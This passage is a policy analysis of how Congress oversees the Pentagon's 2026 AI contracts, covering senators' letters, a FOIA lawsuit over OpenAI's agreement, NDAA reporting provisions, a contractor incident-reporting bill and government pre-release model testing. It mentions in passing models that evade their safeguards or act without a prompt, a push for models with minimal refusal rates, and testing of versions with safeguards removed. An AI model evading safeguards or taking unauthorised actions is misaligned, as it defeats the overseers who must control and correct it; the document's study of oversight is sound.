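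On 23 March Warren (2026) sent two letters, with replies due on 6 April. She asked Hegseth for the full contract terms that the Pentagon had offered OpenAI and Anthropic, and for the less intrusive measures it had considered before designating Anthropic. She asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for the signed agreement and every amendment. She also asked how much of the military's input to the models OpenAI's cleared staff could see, and whether the company would cut off access if the Pentagon crossed one of OpenAI's limits. Warren wrote that it was impossible to assess the safeguards without the full contract.

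Two days later six Democratic senators, led by Warner, sent identical letters with nine questions to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft AI and Meta (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which models the military had, on which networks, and whether the contracts required human involvement in autonomous attacks. They also asked whether anything in a contract limited a company's freedom to notify Congress of unlawful use. They did not ask for the contracts themselves. The companies had nine days to answer and could send classified details by courier.

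The senators' approach was more realistic than Warren's. Without revealing any secret, a company can say whether a clause restricts it from talking to Congress, and a refusal to answer would also be informative. But the senators would have to accept the companies' descriptions of their own contracts, whereas the text Warren requested would have allowed a check.

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, after the May agreements. This time she asked for the contract language for all eight companies, including changes either side had proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the terms were identical, and how the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. She also asked whether anyone at the Pentagon had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. The answers were due on 20 July, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

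### What came back

The best evidence of how the Pentagon treated Warren's March letter is her July letter, in which she complained of the Pentagon's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers. She still cited OpenAI's public blog post for the wording of its contract, which suggests that OpenAI had not sent her the signed copy. By early December 2026, no substantive reply to any of these letters had become public. The Pentagon or the companies may have answered some of them privately, and senators on cleared committees could not publish a classified reply.

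The Pentagon does not appear to have explained its silence, so its position has to be inferred from its actions elsewhere. It answers some questions in general terms. On 10 March, for instance, its head of legislative affairs replied to senators who had asked about possible conflicts of interest at a Pentagon lending office. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the inspector general, the reply said the office was "committed to upholding the highest ethical standards" but barely explained how it made decisions. In October 2025 the department also ordered staff to send their dealings with Congress through the legislative affairs office, so a programme manager would need permission to answer a senator.

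The Pentagon has some reason to be cautious, since agencies receive far more letters than they can answer fully, many written partly for the press, and a contract can contain a supplier's secrets. These concerns justify redactions or a closed briefing, but they do not explain why a senator on the Armed Services Committee could not learn whether the eight contracts had the same terms.

In their letter to the inspector general, the senators also cited the financial disclosure of Emil Michael, who oversaw the Pentagon's AI portfolio. They wrote that he held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock when the department added xAI to the July 2025 awards, and that he later sold it under a divestiture order at a profit of $24 million. Officials must file these disclosures whether or not anyone asks, while the Pentagon can choose whether to answer a letter.

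Hearings produced more information, though the Pentagon mostly chose what to disclose. In written Pentagon testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on 14 May, Stanley (2026) said the war in Iran had validated the department's AI strategy, and reported four times as many users and eight times as much daily AI data consumption. These figures show how fast the military adopted the tools, but a committee would have to ask separately how often the tools were wrong.

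Critics testified in September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from human rights groups and research institutes, and none from the Pentagon or an AI company. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September, apparently this one, doubted that human approval is enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. That is a serious argument, but the hearing had no witnesses who could test it against actual operations.

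Democrats kept writing letters through the summer and autumn. On 13 July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a demand for the results of the military's investigation into the 28 February attack. IANS reported that Warner, Reed and Coons were still seeking investigations of AI failures in September. In late October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11 November. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they wanted to discuss President Trump's reported use of xAI's Grok, including vendor contracts and rules for keeping records of the conversations. They argued that the president's prompts and the chatbot's answers are presidential records and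 so belong to the public by law. By early December nobody had publicly reported that the briefing took place.

Letters work better when the chair signs them. In autumn 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Reed, its senior Democrat, released two joint letters to Hegseth asking for the orders and legal reasoning behind the military's strikes on suspected drug traffickers. One letter cited earlier defence acts that already required the Pentagon to share such orders. Within months Congress had withheld part of his office's travel budget until he delivered strike videos and other overdue material. Warren's letters had no chair's signature and were not backed by a statute requiring the Pentagon to hand over AI contracts or by a threat to its budget.

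Unanswered letters can support later demands. In December 2018, shortly before Democrats took over the House, Elijah Cummings sent 51 letters renewing requests that the Trump administration and others had not satisfied. He was about to become chair of the Oversight Committee, so the recipients knew that subpoenas could follow. A letter like Warren's of July 2026 would give a future chair a list of documents to demand.

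### Asking the company instead

If the Pentagon refuses to give a committee a contract, the committee can ask the supplier, which has its own copy. The supplier may share its own trade secrets with Congress, because the Trade Secrets Act restricts federal employees rather than suppliers. The contract itself is a bigger obstacle. Pentagon contracts commonly bar suppliers from releasing even unclassified information about the work without an official's approval, and other transaction agreements can include the same term. Such a clause does not override a subpoena, so a company willing to cooperate has another reason to ask the committee for one.

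Classified terms are harder to obtain. A company may share them only with people the government has authorised to receive them, and in practice it would check with the Pentagon before briefing a committee. The law treats a committee more favourably than a lone senator. The statute that makes it a crime to disclose secrets about communications intelligence, the NSA's main business, exempts information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". The letters from Warner's group would probably not count as such a demand, because they came from six senators and not from a committee.

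The company may also know less than a committee expects. Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the school strike. Warner's group asked whether engineers with clearances had any way to alert executives who lacked them. If they have no way to do so, a chief executive could truthfully tell Congress that he knows of no misuse while one of his employees is seeing it. A committee would do better to question the engineers in a closed session.

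A committee could also subpoena the company. The Senate's enforcement statute covers private companies and has worked before. In 2016, during a subcommittee investigation into links between adverts on the website Backpage and sex trafficking, senators voted 96–0 to enforce a subpoena against the site's chief executive. A judge ordered him to comply that August.

The executive branch can intervene when the papers involve national security. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was prepared to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court ruled for neither side. It told Congress and the executive to negotiate, and later proposed a compromise that let staff inspect a sample of the documents. An AI company under subpoena could likewise be willing to hand over its contract while the government asks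 a court to forbid it. Even then, the committee would be negotiating over specific documents under a judge's supervision, which none of the 2026 letters achieved.

So far the requests have gone mostly to companies that want more Pentagon business. Warner's group did not write to Anthropic, which signed one of the original four agreements and has already lost the Pentagon as a customer. A committee that wanted to understand those agreements could start with Anthropic. The senators have also looked for ways to make suppliers report without being asked. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would make large AI contractors report security incidents to the Pentagon. Its sponsors are Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who had signed the March letters.

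### The freedom of information lawsuit

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). An agency may withhold classified information, confidential business information and internal drafts, among other things. If it refuses or delays, the requester can sue, and the agency has to justify to a judge what it withheld. The judge can read the disputed pages in private, although courts usually defer to officials on what is properly classified.

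The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group. The pages include OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, which was part of what Warren had requested from Altman in March.

The government redacted the parts that mattered most for oversight. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the February amendment may well contain the answers to Warren's questions about what OpenAI's staff can see and when the company can step in. Officials also removed the text under a heading about testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models", which an earlier document released by the government defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates".

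That definition led to a dispute over which version of the contract was final, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The publication had asked only for final contracts, and no page it received was marked as a draft. A separate document showed that both sides had agreed on 6 February to an expanded contract with the same version number. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case confirmed to The Intercept that it had the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days afterwards, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

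The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so it is not a neutral party, but the government's changing answers do not depend on its view of the company. The mix-up could be an honest filing mistake. Even so, the Pentagon's lawyers could not immediately say which version of a major AI contract was in force, and OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full contract to settle the matter.

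Other requests have produced much less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a company more than $100,000 for work related to generative AI, and 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes receiving fully blacked-out pages in response to a request about it. Suing does not guarantee a quick result either. In another journalist's case about military AI, the Pentagon withheld 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure. Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) reports that the judge found the Pentagon's explanation inadequate but rejected both sides' requests for a ruling, so the Pentagon could try again to justify the withholding.

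Anthropic's lawsuits also forced disclosure, because the government had to defend its designation in court. Michael's memorandum and emails became evidence, as did the notices Hegseth had sent to the committees. These documents revealed far more of the Pentagon's reasoning than any letter from Congress had. But a company sues to protect its own interests, and OpenAI and Google have no dispute with the Pentagon that would put their contracts before a judge.

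FOIA states that it gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so a committee can demand the pages that The Intercept received blacked out. The Justice Department has long read this provision as covering committees and their chairs, and it treats an individual member's request like anyone else's. On that reading, Warren has the same legal right to OpenAI's contract as a journalist. She could file her own request and sue, but she would probably receive the same redacted pages.

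## Laws written for military and intelligence AI

When officials ignore a letter, Congress can pass a law that requires them to report. Such a law helps the minority party most, because the report normally goes to a whole committee, and a member like Warren can read it without the chair's support.

Congress does most of its lawmaking on AI through the NDAA, the defence policy act that it passes every year even when other bills fail. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Most of these provisions order the Pentagon to write policies, set up committees or brief Congress. The table covers the sections that matter most for oversight, none of which requires officials to show Congress an AI contract.

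| Section | Who must act | What they must produce | Who receives it | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A Pentagon team under the chief AI officer | A method for assessing AI models, then the assessments | Defence committees, through briefings | Not covered |
| 1535 | A committee of senior defence officials | A report on advanced AI, due 31 January 2027 | Defence committees, and the public in part | Not covered |
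| 1061 | The defence secretary | A notice of each waiver of the autonomous weapons policy | Defence committees | Not covered |
| 6601 | The NSA | Guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage | Other agencies, researchers and companies | Not covered |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies | Performance tracking and model contract terms | Mainly the agencies themselves | Optional wording only |
| 6603 | The director of national intelligence | Testing policies for public models on classified systems | Intelligence agencies | Not covered |

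### Assessing the Pentagon's models

Section 1533 is the broadest of these provisions. It orders the Pentagon to set up a team, led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write one standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, security, compliance with ethical principles and documentation of a model's development, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon must use the method to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

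Officials must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of four steps: setting up the team, naming lead offices for particular fields, finishing the method and finishing the assessments. If the Pentagon met its deadlines, the first briefing took place by 1 July 2026. On 6 July Warren was still asking Hegseth for the basic terms of the AI agreements. The briefing need not have covered those terms, since officials only have to describe their progress in carrying out section 1533.

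Contracts still affect how well the method can work. A company has to give the Pentagon documents about a model's development only if its agreement requires it. The Air Force has told GAO that its suppliers' proprietary models lack this kind of transparency.

Congress set no minimum performance standard and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Basumallik and colleagues accept that detailed standards in a statute could quickly go out of date. They are more worried about the timetable, because the method is not due until June 2027 and companies release new frontier models many times a year. GAO also found that the office in charge is short of staff.

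A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or the department's other functions, and it is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot on the general secret network would easily have 500 users, but a model inside a special access programme might never reach that number because access is restricted. Section 1533 therefore has the opposite gap from section 119, which covers secret work only if access to it is unusually restricted. A small special access programme would require notice to Congress under section 119, but the model inside it might not be assessed under section 1533.

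The definition also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses solely for research or testing and has not deployed in operations. This is reasonable for laboratory experiments, but the 2025 AI agreements are prototype agreements, and the department could postpone an assessment for as long as it described the work as a trial.

### Planning for more advanced AI

Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. Congress did not define that term. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains it as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the deputy secretary must send its findings to the congressional defence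 committees by 31 January 2027.

The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It must cover the likely course of AI development, the plans of US adversaries, and safeguards that keep people making decisions "to the extent practical". The section does not require the department to report its existing agreements with companies.

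The Pentagon had to set up the steering committee by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was still no public sign that it had. It may have done so without an announcement, which the law does not require. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that the work becomes a formality. The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and need only meet every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due. Its members include the deputy heads of the armed services, who have little spare time and may leave the drafting to subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements. The committee will exist for 11 months after the report, but the law requires only that it meet during that time.

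### Waivers for autonomous weapons

Section 1061 is narrower and more precise. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the notice must be unclassified, again with a secret annex if the secretary thinks one necessary.

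Congress added these requirements over three years. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act required yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 added the waiver notices and extended the yearly reports to cover legal reviews.

Committees learn of a waiver only after the Pentagon has granted it, and the department does not have to tell them if it extends the waiver beyond the expected date. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring notice of extensions.

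The directive also governs only weapons, so it probably does not apply to a model that helps an analyst pick targets for a person to approve. The reported use of Claude for "target identification" in Iran would therefore not have required a waiver, and the committees would have received no notice of it.

### The intelligence agencies

Sections 6601 to 6603 come from the yearly intelligence authorisation act, which Congress included in the NDAA. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance to help AI companies and agencies protect their advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. Congress does not learn from this guidance which models the NSA itself uses.

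Section 6602 deals more with purchasing. Each agency head must track the performance of the agency's AI, including systems it buys, and consider safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness, among other things. The intelligence agencies' chief information officer must also draft model contract terms. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* explains that these terms cover data rights, dependence on a supplier's proprietary information and competition between suppliers. Agencies do not have to use the terms, but a committee could still ask an agency which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

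The performance records could be even more useful. The intelligence committees already have a legal right to material on intelligence activities, and under section 6602 agencies should now have evaluations to show them. But WilmerHale notes that Congress gave the agencies little guidance on how to evaluate a model, so the results may be hard to compare.

Section 6603 applies to publicly available models that intelligence agencies run in classified environments. The director of national intelligence must set policies for testing them in common uses such as translation and recognising objects in images. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes sections 6602 and 6603 together as a "high-level overview" of how agencies should manage the risks.

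Section 6603 also states that nothing in it authorises intelligence officials to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". This prevents officials from citing section 6603 as their authority for such a request, but does not forbid the request itself. The clause also may not cover a request for a model that rarely refuses military tasks, like the one in the OpenAI drafts, since a refusal to help plan an attack is not obviously a viewpoint.

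Section 1513 could also change actual contracts. It orders the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, and to amend its purchasing rules "or take other similar action" to apply them to contractors. If the Pentagon only amends the rules, the standards will not automatically apply to other transaction agreements like those it signed in July 2025.

### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

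The next NDAA was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with a Senate committee's.

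By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed that the final package would include three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and they expected to release it within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The AI provisions could still change in that package or be dropped from it.

The two versions differ most on autonomous weapons. The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force". Officials would need procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack.

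The Senate Armed Services Committee would put much of the policy itself into law. It says in its summary that the bill would codify the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with standards for human judgement and testing, a list of prohibited uses, and a central repository for incident reports. A future defence secretary could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting a directive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, however, the Senate text does not say whether the Pentagon could still waive the review. If it could, section 1061 might need amending, because it requires notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", not under a statute.

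The repository could supply information that the companies lack, because the military units that use the models see the mistakes. The committee does not mention access for Congress in its summary, so the final text would need to give the defence committees a right to read the incident reports, or at least to receive a regular count of them.

The Senate bill would also order GAO to examine how the Pentagon uses nondisclosure agreements and protects its whistleblowers. It would order studies of how to run commercial online software on classified networks and of how AI affects soldiers' essential skills.

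Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the House is more favourable to industry on purchasing, while the Senate bill has many reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a roadmap for modernising the networks that carry top secret and special access work. The roadmap covers the networks, not the models, but a committee could use it to start finding out where the most sensitive models run.

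The intelligence committees write a separate bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would ban certain AI models from the agencies' systems. It would also have officials review AI security flaws under the process the government uses to decide whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret. Another provision concerns reports on novel uses of AI. Current law lets agencies decide whether a new use is "significant" enough to report in advance, so a specific duty to report would remove an excuse for not doing so.

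The House and Senate intelligence committees normally negotiate a joint text. If Congress attaches it to the NDAA, as it did in 2025, members will vote on the intelligence agencies' AI rules in the same bill as warships and military pay.

### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would put reporting duties on companies. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write rules for contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Banks presents it as a way to stop spies and thieves, while Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

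Companies would have to describe their security practices and say who has access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. Defence contractors already face the same limit for many cyber incidents, so large suppliers should be able to meet it. The company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from when it discovered that the problem was material. This would let the company decide when the seven days began, and a firm worried about its next contract might take a long time to conclude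 that a problem was material.

The $100 million threshold could leave out the companies the sponsors have in mind, depending on how the final text measures an agreement's value. A threshold based on announced ceilings would cover all four of the 2025 agreements, including OpenAI's, and would be easy to apply because the Pentagon has published the figures. A threshold based on money obligated so far would exclude OpenAI's agreement, and it would miss most young AI programmes until long after the military had come to rely on them.

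Even a duty based on a contract's ceiling price would miss a company that supplies its model through another contractor, as Anthropic did through Palantir. The rules would need to cover a model's maker even when another company sells the model to the government. The Pentagon also gave no dollar values when it announced the May 2026 agreements. Basing the duty on whether a frontier model runs on a military network, instead of on price, would avoid both problems.

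The companies would send their reports to the Pentagon. Unless the final text also gives copies to the defence committees, a senator who wanted to read them would have to ask Hegseth, as Warren did for the contracts. Limiting circulation has some justification, because a foreign spy could use a list of a laboratory's security weaknesses, and companies will be more candid if few people read their answers. Congress could stay informed while limiting circulation by requiring immediate notice to the committees' leaders of a major theft or model failure, and a classified summary of the rest twice a year.

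The reports would mostly cover events inside the companies. The Pentagon would learn from them whether someone had stolen a model, but they would not show Congress how the Pentagon had used it.

### Limits on use

Congress has been more willing to ban suppliers of technology than uses of it. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with case-by-case exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. An earlier NDAA placed similar restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

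Congress has occasionally restricted what American suppliers may do. Section 1654 of the 2026 act forbids the Pentagon from developing or operating a missile defence system that relies on a paid subscription to shoot down a target. According to WilmerHale, Congress treats the decision to shoot as a government function that officials cannot delegate. The same reasoning could apply to an AI service that chooses targets.

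In 2023, lawmakers from both parties proposed a ban on using federal money to let an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The NDAA for fiscal 2025 instead declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy statement is weaker than a spending ban, but committees can use it as a standard when they question officials.

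Congress has also considered restricting government purchases of data, an issue that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, "all lawful uses" would have covered fewer of the uses that worried Anthropic, and the company would have had less reason to insist on its own restriction.

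The main objection to writing such limits into law is that they can go out of date faster than Congress can amend them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider it. This would work best if the Pentagon had to report problems before the expiry date. Otherwise, members would vote on renewal with little more information than they had the first time.

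### The June 2026 memorandum

The president can set AI policy for the national security agencies without Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the defence secretary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". It also gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, followed by yearly reviews.

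The earlier presidential policy was President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from late 2024. It led to a framework that listed high-risk uses of AI and prohibited others, such as removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The framework also told agencies to inventory their high-impact uses every year. It was still in force in December 2025, according to WilmerHale.

Biden's framework began with uses that agencies should avoid or watch closely, while the orders in Trump's memorandum that Basumallik and colleagues describe concern faster buying and a weapons policy that respects the chain of command. None of those orders requires a report to Congress or an inventory. Supporters of Trump's approach can reasonably argue that it is also dangerous for an agency to depend on one supplier or be stuck with an old model.

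The memorandum's deadlines may conflict with the ones Congress set. Agencies had until early October 2026 to speed up their purchasing, but the Pentagon's method for assessing models is not due until June 2027. The department could therefore buy several generations of models before it has an agreed way to judge them. Officials are unlikely to wait, because Hegseth's AI strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus thinks the department might apply section 1533 with less concern for safety than the text suggests.

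The memorandum may still have led indirectly to a briefing for Congress. If Hegseth changed Directive 3000.09 by the deadline in early September, the fiscal 2024 law entitled the defence committees to a briefing by early October on the changes and the reasons for them.

Congress can also have trouble getting access to presidential memoranda. In 2018 Trump signed a classified memorandum that made it easier for the military to carry out cyber operations. Members of both parties asked to see it, but the White House did not let the defence committees read it until 2020, after Congress had required access in the NDAA. Congress could use a similar provision to require access to any classified part of the national security agencies' AI policy.

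### How much a required report is worth

Required reports have advantages over letters. The duty to report remains when control of a committee changes, and both parties receive the answer. A deadline gives committee staff a date on which to start asking questions. Sometimes the requirement is also useful within the department, because officials have to find out the answer before they can report it.

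When the Pentagon misses a deadline, Congress usually has to threaten its funding, as it did with the travel budget of Hegseth's office. The reporting duties in sections 1533, 1535 and 1061 carry no such penalty. Reports can also lapse, as the yearly ones on special access programmes did, or contain serious errors, like those GAO found in the Pentagon's 2023 report on other transaction agreements.

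Too many reports can be as bad as too few, because the staff who write them have other work and a committee that requires hundreds cannot read them all carefully. The most useful reporting requirement in the 2026 provisions is probably the waiver notice in section 1061. The Pentagon must state a few facts about one decision within 30 days, and a committee can check those facts against the department's records. The steering committee's report will be longer and will attract more attention, but officials could fill it with forecasts and general principles that nobody can test.

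AI makes this difference more important. Assembling a long report from older documents is an obvious use for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. With careful use, a model could help the department meet deadlines that it now misses and catch clerical mistakes like the one that spoiled the 2023 report. But if staff used it carelessly, it could produce a convincing strategy that no senior official had thought about, or invent a figure that a busy reviewer missed. A committee could not easily tell from the finished text whether staff had used the model carefully.

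Banning AI from the drafting would be hard to enforce and lose its benefits. Congress could instead make a named official certify that staff had checked each factual statement against the original records, and require the Pentagon to keep those records for GAO. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would require AI companies to certify what they tell the Pentagon every 90 days.

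## Model testing, early access and technical expertise

A senator who obtained the complete agreement between the Pentagon and OpenAI would learn what the company had promised and what the military may do with its model, but not how the model behaves. Engineers can check an aircraft against its specification, but nobody can write down in advance everything a frontier model will do, because its behaviour comes from training. Both the company and the government can also change the model later without amending the contract.

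### What the contract text leaves out

A model in military use has several layers that people can change separately. The company trains the model and may train it further for one kind of work, as OpenAI did to produce GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for defensive cybersecurity. The model also receives standing instructions before every conversation. Separate programs called filters may block certain questions or answers. A contractor may build the model into a larger product and connect it to other data, as Palantir did with Claude in Maven.

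MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* recounts a harmless example that OpenAI disclosed in spring 2026. The company's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, more often with each generation. OpenAI traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded such metaphors. It had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, so it suppressed the habit with an added instruction. Nobody had intended the change, and a customer's contract would not have mentioned the habit or the fix.

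On a classified network, the same methods could make a model refuse fewer requests, as described in the disputed OpenAI drafts. A committee that read the contract would know who may change the model's settings, but not what the current settings are. Mistakes can also come from other parts of the product. A better model might still have failed with the outdated geographical data reportedly used in the Minab strike.

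To reconstruct what a model did, an overseer would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with the date of each change | Which model people were using when they made a decision | The agency and its cloud provider |
| Test results | How often the model is wrong on a given task, and what dangerous things it can do | The agency, the company and government testers |
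| Changes to safeguards | When anyone retrained the model, edited its instructions or switched off a filter | The company, the agency or a contractor |
| Usage logs | What people asked and what the model answered | The agency |
| Incident reports | Wrong targets, invented intelligence, actions nobody had authorised | The military unit or intelligence office concerned |

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so records should already exist for every approved version. Changes to safeguards seem most likely to go unrecorded, because an engineer can make one in minutes by editing the instructions.

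Usage logs are the most revealing records and the hardest to use. If a classified system has close to the 1.3 million users of the Pentagon's unclassified platform, a committee can read only a tiny sample. The logs would also be among the government's most sensitive files, since they show what analysts are looking for and what they do not know. Auditors therefore have good reason to read them inside the agency and to choose the sample themselves. A committee might first ask how long the agency keeps the logs.

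### Early access to unreleased models

The government also examines frontier models under agreements other than purchase contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests them for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping make a chemical weapon. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their public release since 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

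On 5 May 2026 the office announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. The office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Companies often give the testers a version with reduced safeguards or none, so the testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals.

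The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. Its founding members included the Defense Department and the NSA, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The announcement does not give the agreements' terms, the names of the models or any results. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found no public statement from the three companies about the removal, but described the testing as probably continuing.

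These tests are encouraging for a committee because government experts have examined models from companies that supply the military, and Pentagon staff could take part. But CAISI looks mainly for dangerous abilities, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws can still misread a satellite image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that the Pentagon lacks its own standard safety benchmarks and so risks buying models that underperform. Section 1533's assessment method should eventually fill this gap.

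Early access can also benefit the agencies that do the testing, because measuring how well a model finds software flaws shows them how useful it would be for attacking foreign networks. The think tank IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, although the NSA was reportedly starting to use it.

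### The testing becomes more secret

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the design. A company may volunteer a model for up to 30 days of testing before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump had turned down a draft that allowed 90 days.

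The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to two White House officials. He wrote because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

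On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to explain the blocked reports and the deleted documents by 1 September. He also asked about the office's leadership. The administration had removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

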